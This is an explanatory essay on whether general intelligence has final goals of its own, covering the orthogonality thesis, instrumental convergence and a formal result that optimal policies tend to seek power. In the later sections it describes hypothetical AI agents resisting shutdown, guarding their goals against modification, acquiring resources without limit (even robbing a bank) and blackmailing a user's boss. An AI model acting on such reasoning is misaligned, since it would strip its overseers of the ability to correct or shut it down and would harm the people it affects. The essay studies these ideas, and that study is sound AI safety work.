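# Does general intelligence have ultimate goals of its own?

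## What would it mean for intelligence to have an ultimate goal?

An ultimate goal, or final goal, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An agent is anything that chooses actions based on its goals and beliefs, such as a person, an animal or, on most accounts, some computer programs. Philosophers, economists, biologists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether intelligence comes with final goals. Some hold that intelligence tends toward particular goals wherever it arises, usually gathering resources, gaining control or becoming more intelligent. Some see wealth and control as outward signs of intelligence. Others hold that intelligence is a capacity, like strength, that can serve almost any goal. On this view, wealth and power are at most means that many agents have in common.

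The dispute is much older than computers. Aristotle asked in *Politics* (around 350 BC) why people pile up money without limit, and in the *Leviathan* chapter "Of the Difference of Manners" (1651), Thomas Hobbes described a desire for power that ends only in death. AI has made the question more pressing because engineers may build agents whose motives have little to do with human ancestry.

### Money for a house and money for itself

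Suppose Ana and Ben each save part of their wages every month. Ana is saving for a house, while Ben wants money for its own sake. Money is a final goal for Ben, but for Ana it is an instrumental goal, something she wants because it helps her reach another goal. Their bank statements may look alike for years, but if each inherited a house, Ana could stop saving, while Ben would sell his for the money. Similarly, Bostrom (2012) observes in *The Superintelligent Will* that humans often seem to value their own survival for its own sake, while an artificial agent might care about surviving only in order to finish its task.

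Economists and AI researchers often describe an agent's goals with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (2024) writes it as u: S → ℝ, where S is the set of possible states of the world and ℝ is the set of real numbers. A rational agent that is unsure what will happen picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

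Suppose Ana's utility function assigns 1 to every state in which she can have a house and 0 to all others, while Ben's equals the number of dollars he holds. A house costs $300,000. Each can choose between $300,000 for certain and an even chance of $1 million or nothing. For Ana, the certain money has a utility of 1 and the gamble an expected utility of 0.5, so she takes the money. For Ben, the corresponding figures are 300,000 and 500,000, so he gambles. Now suppose each has $150,000, has no other prospect of getting more, and can stake it all on a 40% chance of $300,000. Gambling gives Ana an expected utility of 0.4 instead of 0, so she gambles. It gives Ben 120,000 instead of 150,000, so he declines. Each takes the riskier option in one case and the safer option in the other, so a single episode of hard saving or reckless betting is weak evidence of anyone's final goals.

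Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, points out that a person buying one household product may weigh its price, safety, looks, reliability and much else, with no fixed way to trade one off against another. He concludes that nobody could write down a complete utility function for decisions in the open world. This is a good reason to doubt that people or animals store and consult such a function, but a weaker objection to using one as shorthand for a pattern of preferences.

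### Goals and outcomes

An agent's goal can differ from the state the world ends up in. A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley from anywhere on the slopes, but nobody thinks it wants to be there. Heylighen contrasts a river, which does nothing to refill itself in a drought, with a thirsty animal, which will travel far to find water. *Discovering Agents* (2022) makes this contrast testable by defining agents as systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may block a flow of water perfectly, but it fails this test because it would lie in the same place if it blocked nothing.

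Even genuine agents bring about states that they never aimed at. In a passage from *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that appears in Liberty Fund's *Adam Smith on the natural ordering Tendency of Free Markets*, Smith's man of business "intends only his own gain" and yet promotes an end that he did not intend. Similarly, an animal spits out a bitter berry because of the taste, and so avoids being poisoned. Heylighen describes the sense of taste as a proxy for natural selection, since it stops a harmful action before that action kills the animal. Survival explains why the animal has the sense of taste, but the animal need not be thinking about survival when it spits. In the same way, if the most intelligent agents held most of the wealth, that would not show that any of them had wealth as a final goal.

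### Two senses of general intelligence

Part of the disagreement is about the word "intelligence". In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected psychologists' definitions and found that they shared the idea of success at some objective in surroundings that the individual does not fully know beforehand. They summarize this by saying that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks this among the definitions closest to consensus.

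Legg and Hutter require an intelligent agent to have a goal, because an intelligence with no objective would be unobservable and of no practical consequence, but they do not specify what the goal must be. Their requirement is met even if every agent has a different goal, so it does not imply that all intelligent agents share one. In their formal model, every agent maximises a reward signal, but anything may trigger the reward, just as a trainer can give a dog treats for any trick. Agents that all seek reward may therefore still pursue different things.

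Bostrom uses "intelligence" in much the same narrow sense, to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. To show what this leaves out, he borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom doesn't take a side on that, but says the man could still plan superbly and so be highly intelligent.

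In a wider sense, general intelligence includes judging which goals are worth having. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) illustrates the difference with an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general must keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. The paper also describes an adult who lets a child win at chess after realizing that beating the child was never the point. Aristotle draws a similar contrast in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he describes cleverness as the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set, good or bad. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and the right goal, and he concludes that nobody can have it without being good.

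A brilliant person who devotes themselves to counting grains of sand may be as intelligent as anyone alive in the narrow sense, but their choice of pursuit counts against their intelligence in the wide sense. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about this person and still disagree about whether intelligence leads to worthwhile goals, because one of them defines intelligence to include choosing worthwhile goals.

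Even with the vocabulary settled, there is still disagreement about what reasoning can do. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that a machine could work out that being switched off would stop it from winning at the board game Go, but never see the point of examining its goals. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that an agent needs a standard to compare two goals, and that the standard it has is its present goal. If a machine built to make paperclips is asked whether it should protect ecosystems instead, it will judge by which choice yields more paperclips. Häggström allows that objective moral truths, if there are any, might complicate this answer.

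In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) uses "intelligence" for the capacity to work towards a goal it is given and "wisdom" for the capacity to question that goal. He considers the opposing view, that a sufficiently intelligent agent would already be wise, and answers it partly by citing the orthogonality thesis, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. Anyone who holds the opposing view also rejects that thesis, so this part of his answer assumes what is in dispute. Even if the opposing view were right, it would give no particular reason to expect wealth or power as ultimate goals, since an agent that judged goals well might judge these to be poor ones. The narrow sense of intelligence, which excludes questioning goals, is more useful for asking whether intelligence has goals of its own because it leaves the answer open.

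### Must, tend to, or last

A characteristic goal is a final goal that agents have, or tend to have, because they are intelligent. The claim that such goals exist can mean at least three things, and evidence against one version may not count against another.

On the strictest reading, every intelligent agent must have the goal. A single intelligent agent without it would refute this claim, and if the "must" is a matter of logic, a coherent description of such an agent would be enough. Aristotle tells a story that could serve as a counterexample if the goal is wealth. People reproached the philosopher Thales for his poverty. Foreseeing a large olive harvest, Thales spent the winter putting deposits on all the olive presses in Chios and Miletus, cheaply, since nobody else was bidding, and at harvest time he rented them out at his own price. Aristotle remarks that Thales had shown that philosophers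 can easily be rich but have a different ambition. Aristotle suspects that people credited Thales with the scheme because of his reputation for wisdom, but the story doesn't have to be true to refute a logical claim. A defender could reply that Thales wanted renown, and that renown is a kind of power. But if every possible motive counts as a desire for power, the claim is empty, because no agent could ever refute it.

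A weaker claim is that most intelligent agents will tend to have the goal. A single counterexample like Thales doesn't refute this. Evidence against it would be a fair sample of agents in which the more intelligent are no more likely to have the goal, or in which something other than intelligence explains why they are. Such a sample is hard to get, since humans and the more intelligent animals all evolved on one planet, and their common origin might explain any goals they share. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes correlation, where an agent's intelligence helps to predict its motivations, from convergence, where motivations become more predictable as intelligence rises. Final convergence is the claim that agents' final goals become more alike as intelligence rises. The post's main complaint is that people wrongly infer "intelligence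 and goals are unrelated" from "an intelligent agent could have almost any goal". The complaint is fair, because the possibility of a brilliant agent that only wants to count sand is almost no evidence of how common such agents will be.

It could also be that intelligence does not itself lead to any particular goal, but only agents with the goal will last. Types that survive and grow would then make up more of the population, whether or not they are intelligent. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. A goal that spread in this way would be characteristic of survivors, and connecting it with intelligence would take a further argument. Evidence against the claim would include agents that persist without the goal, or a finding that selection does not distinguish final goals from instrumental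 ones. For example, if a slump ruins everyone with less than $50,000 in savings, Ana, who wants money for a house, and Ben, who loves money for its own sake, may both come through it.

### Aristotle on wealth and Hobbes on power

Aristotle held that wealth is an instrument for running a household or a state, and that a good life requires only a limited amount of it. People adopted coin to make exchange easier, and some then made a trade of exchange itself. The household manager and the trader both use money, but the manager uses it for a further end, while the trader's end is to accumulate it. Aristotle argues that every art pursues its end without limit, as medicine pursues health, but pursues its means only as far as the end requires. Someone who hoards money without limit has therefore made it the end.

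Aristotle's account of why people do this makes the test less reliable than it looks. Hoarders, he writes, are intent on living rather than on living well, and because their desires are unlimited, they want unlimited means of satisfying them. Others seek the good life in bodily pleasures and pursue the property that pays for them. Some of these people still want money as a means, but to satisfy desires that have no limit. Aristotle regards endless accumulation as a mistake about ends and nowhere treats it as a sign of intelligence.

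Hobbes gives another reason why someone might pursue a means without limit. He denies that there is any utmost aim or greatest good, and describes happiness as a continual passage of desire from one object to the next. People want to secure the way to their future desires as well as to enjoy the present one. From this he concludes that all mankind has "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power". Even people who don't hope for greater delight and could be content with moderate power may seek more, he writes, because they cannot otherwise secure the power and means to live well that they already have. A farmer satisfied with one field may still want the next if an enemy could attack from it.

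On this explanation, power remains a means, however long people pursue it. Hobbes supports this with the example of kings, who develop new desires once they have secured their power by laws at home or wars abroad: some want fame from conquest, others ease and sensual pleasure, and others admiration for some art or ability. The explanation also depends on people having rivals and enough foresight to worry about them, which suggests that more foresight might strengthen the desire for power and lasting security might weaken it. Hobbes does not tie this desire to intelligence. He writes that the desire for knowledge inclines people to obey a common power, because it contains a desire for leisure, and he attributes political ambition to people with a strong opinion of their own wisdom.

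Later writers have offered six main arguments that lead from intelligence to wealth, power or growth:

- Agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means, an idea known as instrumental convergence, although *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds no satisfactory general proof of it for power.
- An agent that pursues a widely useful means for long enough may come to want it for itself.
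- Competition may leave only those agents that seek growth and control.
- Some physicists propose that intelligent behaviour is at bottom a tendency to keep as many future options open as possible.
- Some philosophers argue that agency has a constitutive aim, one that a thing must have in order to count as an agent at all.
- Success may be the proper measure of intelligence, in which case getting rich or gaining control would itself be a display of it.

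## Can any goal be combined with any level of intelligence?

The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom set it out in 2012, holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. An AI of any ability might, for example, want only to calculate decimal places of pi forever. Bostrom allowed for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that can alter itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also noted that a possible combination may be hard to build. People who knew how to build a superintelligent agent, one far more capable than any human, might still not know how to give it the goal they had chosen.

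The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the reference website Arbital. In the weak form, for any goal an agent could feasibly work on, a highly intelligent agent could exist that pursues it. In the strong form, that agent need not be any more complicated or inefficient than the goal itself requires.

Yudkowsky supports both forms by imagining aliens who pay humans a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same factual questions, so it should be able to answer them at least as well. The strong form would be false if, for example, such an agent could keep its goal only by failing to notice how pointless paperclips are, and this made it a worse planner. Neither form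 covers goals that nobody could achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

### Beliefs and ends

The thesis has roots in the work of the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who learns that it is sunny outside will go out only if they also want something they would get by going out, such as warmth. If Hume was right, greater intelligence can give an agent more accurate beliefs, but those beliefs will not give it a final goal unless it already wants something.

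Hume also observed that writers on morality slide from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be. The Arbital article relies on only a small part of this idea. An agent can predict how many paperclips a plan would produce without deciding whether paperclips are good. A paperclip-making agent needs only factual answers of this kind, so its success would not show whether paperclips are worth making.

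Philosophers still dispute Hume's view, and some think anyone who fully grasped a moral truth would be motivated by it. Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could hold even if they are right. An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override any such belief, or be highly intelligent without ever acquiring the belief. Someone might also build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires. As *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out, these arguments depend on assumptions a reader may reject. They show that the thesis does not require Hume's view, but they give little independent reason to believe the thesis.

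### Replacing the score

A more direct argument comes from how a simple planning program works. Suppose such a program runs a workshop with a paperclip machine, a coat-hanger machine, 200 metres of wire and a worn wire cutter. It lists the possible plans, predicts the outcome of each, scores each outcome and carries out the plan whose outcome scored highest.

| Plan for the day | Paperclips | Coat hangers | Wire left (metres) |
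|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Make coat hangers | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Repair the cutter, then make paperclips | 1,400 | 0 | 60 |
| Repair the cutter, then make coat hangers | 0 | 140 | 60 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 200 |

If the score is the number of paperclips, the planner repairs the cutter and makes paperclips. If an engineer changes the score to the number of coat hangers, the planner repairs the cutter and makes coat hangers. If the score is the amount of wire left, it does nothing. It considers the same plans and makes the same predictions in every case. It discovers from its predictions that the repair is worth the time, which is as useful for making coat hangers as for making paperclips. A more intelligent planner would consider more plans and predict their results more accurately, whichever score it used.

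The planner picks the action a with the highest expected utility, Σ P(o | a) u(o), where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o after action a and u is the scoring rule. The engineer replaces u with another function and leaves P and the search unchanged.

The orthogonality thesis is trivially true for an agent built like this. But many intelligent systems, including humans and neural networks, have no separate scoring rule that an engineer could replace, so a general argument for the thesis has to work without one.

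### Armstrong's argument

In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong tries to give such an argument for a restricted version of the thesis, which holds that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" in the narrow sense and excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be less efficient. He also excludes goals too complicated to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to describe. He starts with agents that could exist in theory, then turns to human-level AI that people could build, and finally to superhuman AI.

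His main theoretical example is AIXI, an idealised agent that seeks reward. AIXI considers every computer program that might be generating what it observes. It weights a program of ℓ bits by 2^−ℓ, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. As in Legg and Hutter's model, anything may trigger the reward, so anyone who can measure progress towards a goal can reward AIXI for it.

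No computer could run AIXI exactly, though programs that approximate it are possible in principle. The Arbital article notes that one such program, AIXI-tl, can have goals only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. If an engineer rewarded it whenever a camera showed a diamond, a photograph of one held in front of the lens would earn the same reward. AIXI therefore shows that a supremely capable agent can seek any reward, which is not quite the same as seeking any state of the world.

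Armstrong moves from AIXI to agents that could really exist by imagining a being with AIXI's impossible resources. The being must design an agent that could run in our universe and would pursue some goal G as effectively as possible. If it succeeds, such an agent can exist, even though its designer cannot. Anyone who denies that such an agent can exist for some G must hold that the being would fail, and that a highly motivated human society would also fail if it had a million years to try. They must also hold that no training or evolution could produce a highly effective agent with that goal, and that even a rich society determined to achieve G could not do so.

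Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, and they are for a goal like making paperclips. But that makes denying the thesis implausible, not contradictory. The best possible agent for some other goal might still be a poor planner.

Armstrong argues that if people can build human-level AI at all, they could probably give it any goal that some human has had, from those of religious saints to those of serial killers. The most direct way would be to copy that person's brain in software. To extend the range of goals, he compares the AI to a person with a gun to their head, who may do almost anything the gunman orders. The threat changes the person's goals but not their intelligence. An engineer could put both roles into one program, with a simple component that measures paperclip production and erases a second, more capable component if production falls.

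The capable component in this design still wants to survive for survival's sake, and wants paperclips only as a means. Armstrong can treat paperclips as the whole program's goal because he says an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. He adds that a humanlike component would soon make the paperclips part of its own motivation, as hostages sometimes side with their captors. That may be true of humanlike minds, but we have no reason to expect it of a mind just because it is intelligent.

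Armstrong thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable for superhuman AI. The process that creates such an AI might be unable to produce some kinds of goal, which he calls incompleteness, or it might always lead to one of a small set of goals, which he calls convergence. Against convergence, he argues that designers with a particular goal would try to build an AI that shared it, and would take precautions if they suspected that its goals might drift. Convergence requires all these precautions to fail. He also asks why failures should all lead to the same few goals, since accidents and faulty designs might just as well give AIs a wider range of goals than anyone intended. He concedes that his case against incompleteness is weaker, because the process might be unable to produce some goals even if it can produce most.

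Armstrong also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent AI that only answers questions. A human-level AI with goal G could ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to, then choose the one that best served G. Together they would make a superintelligent agent with goal G. Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore also deny that an oracle could be built, even though every superintelligent agent must be able to predict the results of its actions. A critic could reply that the ability to predict might not work without the goals it developed to serve. Armstrong finds this hard to believe, but he does not disprove it.

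### From possible goals to likely goals

If Armstrong is right, an intelligent agent need not have wealth, power or growth as a final goal, though many still might. A reader commenting on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* borrows an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel: people could in principle give cars any goals, but we can infer almost nothing from this about the goals real cars will have.

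According to the essay, the wording of the thesis also invites confusion. Armstrong writes that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals. He probably meant that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, but readers could easily think he meant that all goals are about equally likely. In a small online poll, 14 of 16 people took the orthogonality thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and final goals. In a reworded version, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible.

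The essay lists several ways in which intelligence and goals could turn out to be related in practice:

- Most developers want AI that is compatible with human life, and building it may not be much harder than building anything else.
- Copying evolved brains, or imitating evolution, may be the easiest way to create general intelligence, and would bring evolved motives with it.
- An agent may be unable to predict social behaviour well without having some real sense of social responsibility.
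- Reasoning may expose conflicts among an agent's goals and lead it to drop some of them. The essay's author, as a child, wanted to be both a palaeontologist and an astronaut, and gave this up on realising how different the necessary skills were.

None of these possibilities shows that intelligence leads to a desire for wealth or power. Copies of human brains might well be ambitious, but they would have inherited their ambition from humans.

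The strong form of the thesis is closer to a claim about likelihood. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, interprets it as saying that an agent's program is about as long as a program for its intelligence (I bits) plus a description of its goal (G bits) plus a constant (c bits). Suppose that a random process creates the programs, and that each extra bit halves a program's chance of appearing. The chance of getting a particular agent is then about 2^−(I + G + c), which equals 2^−c × 2^−I × 2^−G. Because intelligence and goal contribute separate factors, we can't infer an agent's goal from its level of intelligence. Simple goals are the most common at every level. But companies don't write programs at random, so even this result wouldn't let us predict the goals of their AI systems.

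The strong form may not be exactly true. In the discussion below the Arbital article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that some goals might make an agent slightly less efficient. A powerful agent might contain many internal processes, and it would have to spend effort suppressing any that spread at the expense of its overall goal. An agent that simply wanted to reproduce and expand its influence might need less of this effort, because it could let competition change its character.

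Christiano illustrates the possible disadvantage with two projects racing to dominate the world, where luck typically changes each project's productivity by a factor of two. A project with a 5% handicap would win about 48% of the time. More competitors or a longer race would make the handicap matter more.

### The obliqueness thesis

Taylor rejects both the strong form and final convergence. In 2024 she proposed the obliqueness thesis, that agents' values tend to change as they become more intelligent but do not all become the same. If orthogonality is a right angle between intelligence and values, and final convergence is a single diagonal line that every agent follows, her view is a slanted line between them. She developed it partly in response to Nick Land, a philosopher who defends a form of convergence. Her rough guess is that the truth lies about three degrees from the diagonal, though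 she says it is unclear what this figure measures. She accepts that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible, so her criticism largely does not refute the weak form.

One of Taylor's arguments starts from the fact that real agents have limited time to think, so they can't see every consequence of their beliefs at once and have to guess, then revise their guesses. She models this with logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. As the method runs for longer, its probability for a provable statement approaches 1. For a statement that its axioms can neither prove nor refute, the probability can settle at almost any value that fits with the method's other probabilities. More thinking therefore changes reasoners' opinions without making them all agree. Taylor expects values to behave similarly. She also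 points out that some values require certain abilities. For example, an animal that cannot do mathematics will not value elegant proofs as mathematicians do.

A defender of orthogonality can reply that much of this concerns beliefs about how to achieve a goal. A parent who learns that a medicine is useless stops giving it to their child but still wants the child to be well. A goal that depends on an unprovable statement is hard for any agent to pursue, and the strong form already allows for that. The example of mathematics shows that some goals require a minimum of intelligence, which Bostrom accepts, but an agent able to appreciate proofs might still not want to spend its life on them.

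Taylor next argues that greater intelligence can change an agent's whole picture of the world, including the terms in which it understands its goals. An agent built before Einstein might have the final goal of making bells on different planets ring at the same moment. This goal makes sense in Newton's physics, where any two events either happen at the same time or don't. But in Einstein's physics, observers moving relative to one another can disagree about whether distant events are simultaneous, and none of them is uniquely right, so the agent's goal no longer picks out one kind of outcome.

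If an agent's new picture of the world only adds detail to the old one, the agent can easily carry its goal over. Let S be the set of states in the old picture, T the set of states in the new one, and u the agent's utility function on S. If a rule f matches every state in T with the state in S that it refines, the agent can define a utility function v(t) = u(f(t)) for each t in T. Someone who wants a full glass of water can do this after learning that water consists of molecules, because every arrangement of molecules in the glass still counts as full or not full.

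The agent with the bells has no such rule. It could choose the rule that distorts the old picture least, but it would need a way to measure distortion. Taylor argues that rationality does not determine which measure to use, so the choice looks more like a new preference.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to give an agent a permanent goal. It is less damaging to the weak form of the thesis, which requires only that an intelligent agent could have almost any goal that makes sense in an accurate picture of the world. Nobody has shown that a general method for translating goals is impossible, and scientific revolutions leave many everyday goals unchanged. The problem also doesn't push agents towards any particular goal. One agent might decide to ring the bells at the same time according to clocks on Earth and another according to clocks on Mars, and neither choice makes wealth or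 power a final goal.

Taylor's third argument is that beliefs and values are partly interchangeable. Suppose Mia thinks there is a 20% chance of rain, while Tom thinks there is a 50% chance. Each must decide whether to take an umbrella, and their utilities are as follows:

| | Chance of rain | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, dry | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 20% | 10 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
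| Tom | 50% | 4 | 6.4 | 0 | 9.6 |

For Mia, the expected utility is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 if she takes the umbrella and 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 if she leaves it. For Tom, the figures are 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 6.4 = 5.2 and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 9.6 = 4.8, so both take the umbrella. Tom thinks rain is more likely than Mia does, but the umbrella matters less to him if it rains, and the two differences cancel out.

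The same trick works for any set of choices. Let P(s) be the probability that one agent gives to state s, and U(s, a) the utility of action a in that state. Suppose a second agent has any other probabilities Q(s), none of them zero, and the utilities V(s, a) = P(s)U(s, a)/Q(s). Then Q(s)V(s, a) = P(s)U(s, a) in every state, so the two agents assign every action the same expected utility and always make the same choice. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* makes a similar point about a standard theory of choice, whose axioms do not imply that the value a person places on each consequence is the same in every state of the world. Without that assumption, infinitely many sets of probabilities fit the same preferences.

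Taylor concludes that, because the line between beliefs and values depends partly on how an agent is described, it would be odd for intelligence to make agents' beliefs more alike but leave their values untouched. She applies this to Yudkowsky's aliens, who offer to pay people for paperclips. People who took the offer would keep revising their beliefs about which aliens were likely to pay and what counted as a paperclip. If beliefs and values are interchangeable, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake might revise its values in a similar way.

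The calculation shows that an observer cannot always tell from an agent's choices which part is belief and which is value, but the two could still be separate inside the agent. The engineer in the workshop, for example, can store the predictions in one file and the scoring rule in another, and replace either without changing the other. Taylor's argument is stronger for minds without such a division, which may include human brains and AI systems whose beliefs and values both emerge from training.

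### Evolved intelligence and built systems

Heylighen argues that intelligence and goals are not separate in living things. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms survive, so an animal's knowledge of the world developed together with its values. Its eyes pick out dangers and opportunities and largely ignore the background, rather than recording everything neutrally for later judgment.

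He believes that any intelligence in the real world needs values to guide its attention in this way, because no agent can examine everything that might be relevant. AI researchers call this the frame problem. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, has around 30^60, or 4 × 10^88, possible sequences of moves. An agent that tried to judge every sequence by a single final score would never finish.

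Chess programs beat the best human players without examining all those sequences, because they estimate how promising each position is and ignore most of the rest. These estimates depend on the goal. If a programmer told a chess program to lose as quickly as possible, its old estimates would mislead it, so replacing a goal can take more work than it does in the workshop. But the program could learn new estimates by training for the new goal. An agent has reason to use shortcuts that suit its goal because of the frame problem, but the frame problem does not determine what that goal should be.

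Heylighen also argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. These models learn from human writing, which expresses people's values along with their knowledge. He writes that if a user asked one to design a system that maximised paperclip production, it would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible answer.

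Other parts of Heylighen's paper weaken this claim. He accepts that developers must train models to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions or blackmail notes. He also thinks a model might try to save a user's job by finding material to blackmail the user's boss. A model can therefore use what it has learned from people in ways that most of them would condemn. He also describes language models as having no goals of their own and working towards whatever their users ask for, which would mean that the same knowledge can serve many different ends.

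His argument is more convincing as a claim about which goals are likely. A system trained on human writing will probably start with habits and preferences like those of the people who wrote it, and changing them may take a lot of further training. But these preferences would come from the training material, so an equally capable system trained on something else might not share them. Heylighen similarly explains the human desire for wealth, power and status as a product of competition between evolved organisms. He sees no reason to expect it in AI systems that people select for being useful.

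## Do agents with different goals all want resources and power?

In the workshop, the paperclip planner and the coat hanger planner both began by repairing the wire cutter. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with different goals also choose the same means on a much larger scale. This need not be true of every agent, since the planner whose goal was to save wire left the cutter alone.

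### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's list

The first well-known statement of the idea was *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His standard example, which he used in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible.

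Bostrom's 2012 paper lists five goals that would help agents with many different aims: surviving, keeping their final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and acquiring more resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People with very different aims fill in tax returns to stay out of trouble, for example, without feeling an urge to do it.

The chess robot has reason to stop people from unplugging it, even if it has no fear of death, because it can't win any more games once it is unplugged. Bostrom points out that this may not give an agent reason to preserve any particular body. A program that can copy itself might have no reason to protect one copy, as long as something with the same goal carries on.

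An agent also has reason to protect its final goals. If an engineer altered the chess robot so that it wanted to play checkers too, it would play less chess, which is a loss by its current standard. Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro suggests that a defeated system might accept a change that preserved some of its goals if the alternative was destruction. An agent might also adopt a real desire for revenge, because enemies who could see that desire would be less likely to attack. Bostrom gives the example of a person who decides to have a child, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake.

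An agent that improves itself does the work once and keeps the benefit. Suppose the chess robot wins 10 games a day, and could spend five days rewriting its program so that it wins 12. Over 100 days, it would win 95 × 12 = 1,140 games instead of 1,000. Over 20 days, it would win only 180 instead of 200, so a robot with a short future should leave its program alone. More intelligence can also be a waste. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

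Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials, but whether a technology counts as better depends on who is judging. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanized looms may have understood that the machines were more efficient, since that efficiency was about to make their skills lose value.

Resources are useful because most goals require matter, energy, time or computing power. The chess robot could use money for chess books and tutors, and its goal gives it no reason not to rob a bank to get it. Even a modest goal might lead to endless accumulation. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using more resources to check that there were 32. Bostrom notes that this holds only while checking has no relevant drawback and the agent has nothing better to do. He also accepts that acquiring more may not be worthwhile for agents that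 lack easy ways to do it or face rivals of similar strength.

These arguments are most convincing for an agent that has a single goal, can always achieve more of it and cares about a long future. Omohundro says his robot would behave like a human sociopath obsessed with chess, and he recommends building systems with cooperative goals and subjecting them to laws. The drives he describes therefore come from intelligence combined with a narrow goal, and a different goal could outweigh them.

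### One outcome or a choice of three

A small example shows how agents with unrelated goals can share a preference. A robot comes to a fork in the road. The left road leads to town A, and the right road leads to a junction from which the robot can go on to B, C or D. Travel doesn't affect the robot's utility, and the robot will stay in whichever town it reaches. We know nothing about its tastes, so we treat its utilities for the four towns as independent draws from the same continuous distribution.

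Each town is then equally likely to be the robot's favourite, and the chance of a tie is zero. The robot goes left only if its favourite is A, so it goes right with probability 3/4. With n towns on the right instead of three, the probability would be n/(n + 1).

About 750 of 1,000 such robots would choose the road with more options, but none of them would value the options for their own sake. Each would go right only because that road leads to the place it wants to be, though an observer might conclude that robots like having options. If a landslide closed the roads to C and D, a robot on its way to B would lose nothing it cared about.

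It also depends on the extra options having no risk or other drawback. Suppose the utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the right road is dangerous. The robot gets through with probability p and otherwise ends up in a ditch, with utility 0. Let M be its utility for the best town on the right. The robot takes the risk if pM is greater than its utility for A, which happens with probability pM. Since M averages 3/4, the overall probability is 3p/4. If p is 2/3, only half the robots go right, and if p is 1/3, only a quarter do.

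### The theorem of Turner and colleagues

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result in *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021), and the philosopher David Thorstad sets out a simplified version in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). The result concerns an agent that moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A reward t steps in the future counts γ^t times as much as a reward now, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. The rule that assigns each state its reward represents the agent's final goal.

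They define the power that an agent has in state s as:

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from s if it acted optimally, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over the reward rules the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each of the robot's rewards is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, its power is 3/4 at the junction and 1/2 in town A.

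The theorem compares the futures open to an agent in two states. If relabelling the environment's states can make the first state offer every pattern of future visits to states that the second offers, the first gives the agent at least as much power under most reward rules. A companion theorem compares two actions that lead to regions the agent cannot otherwise reach. If one region contains a relabelled copy of the other, the action leading to the larger region is at least as likely to be optimal under most reward rules.

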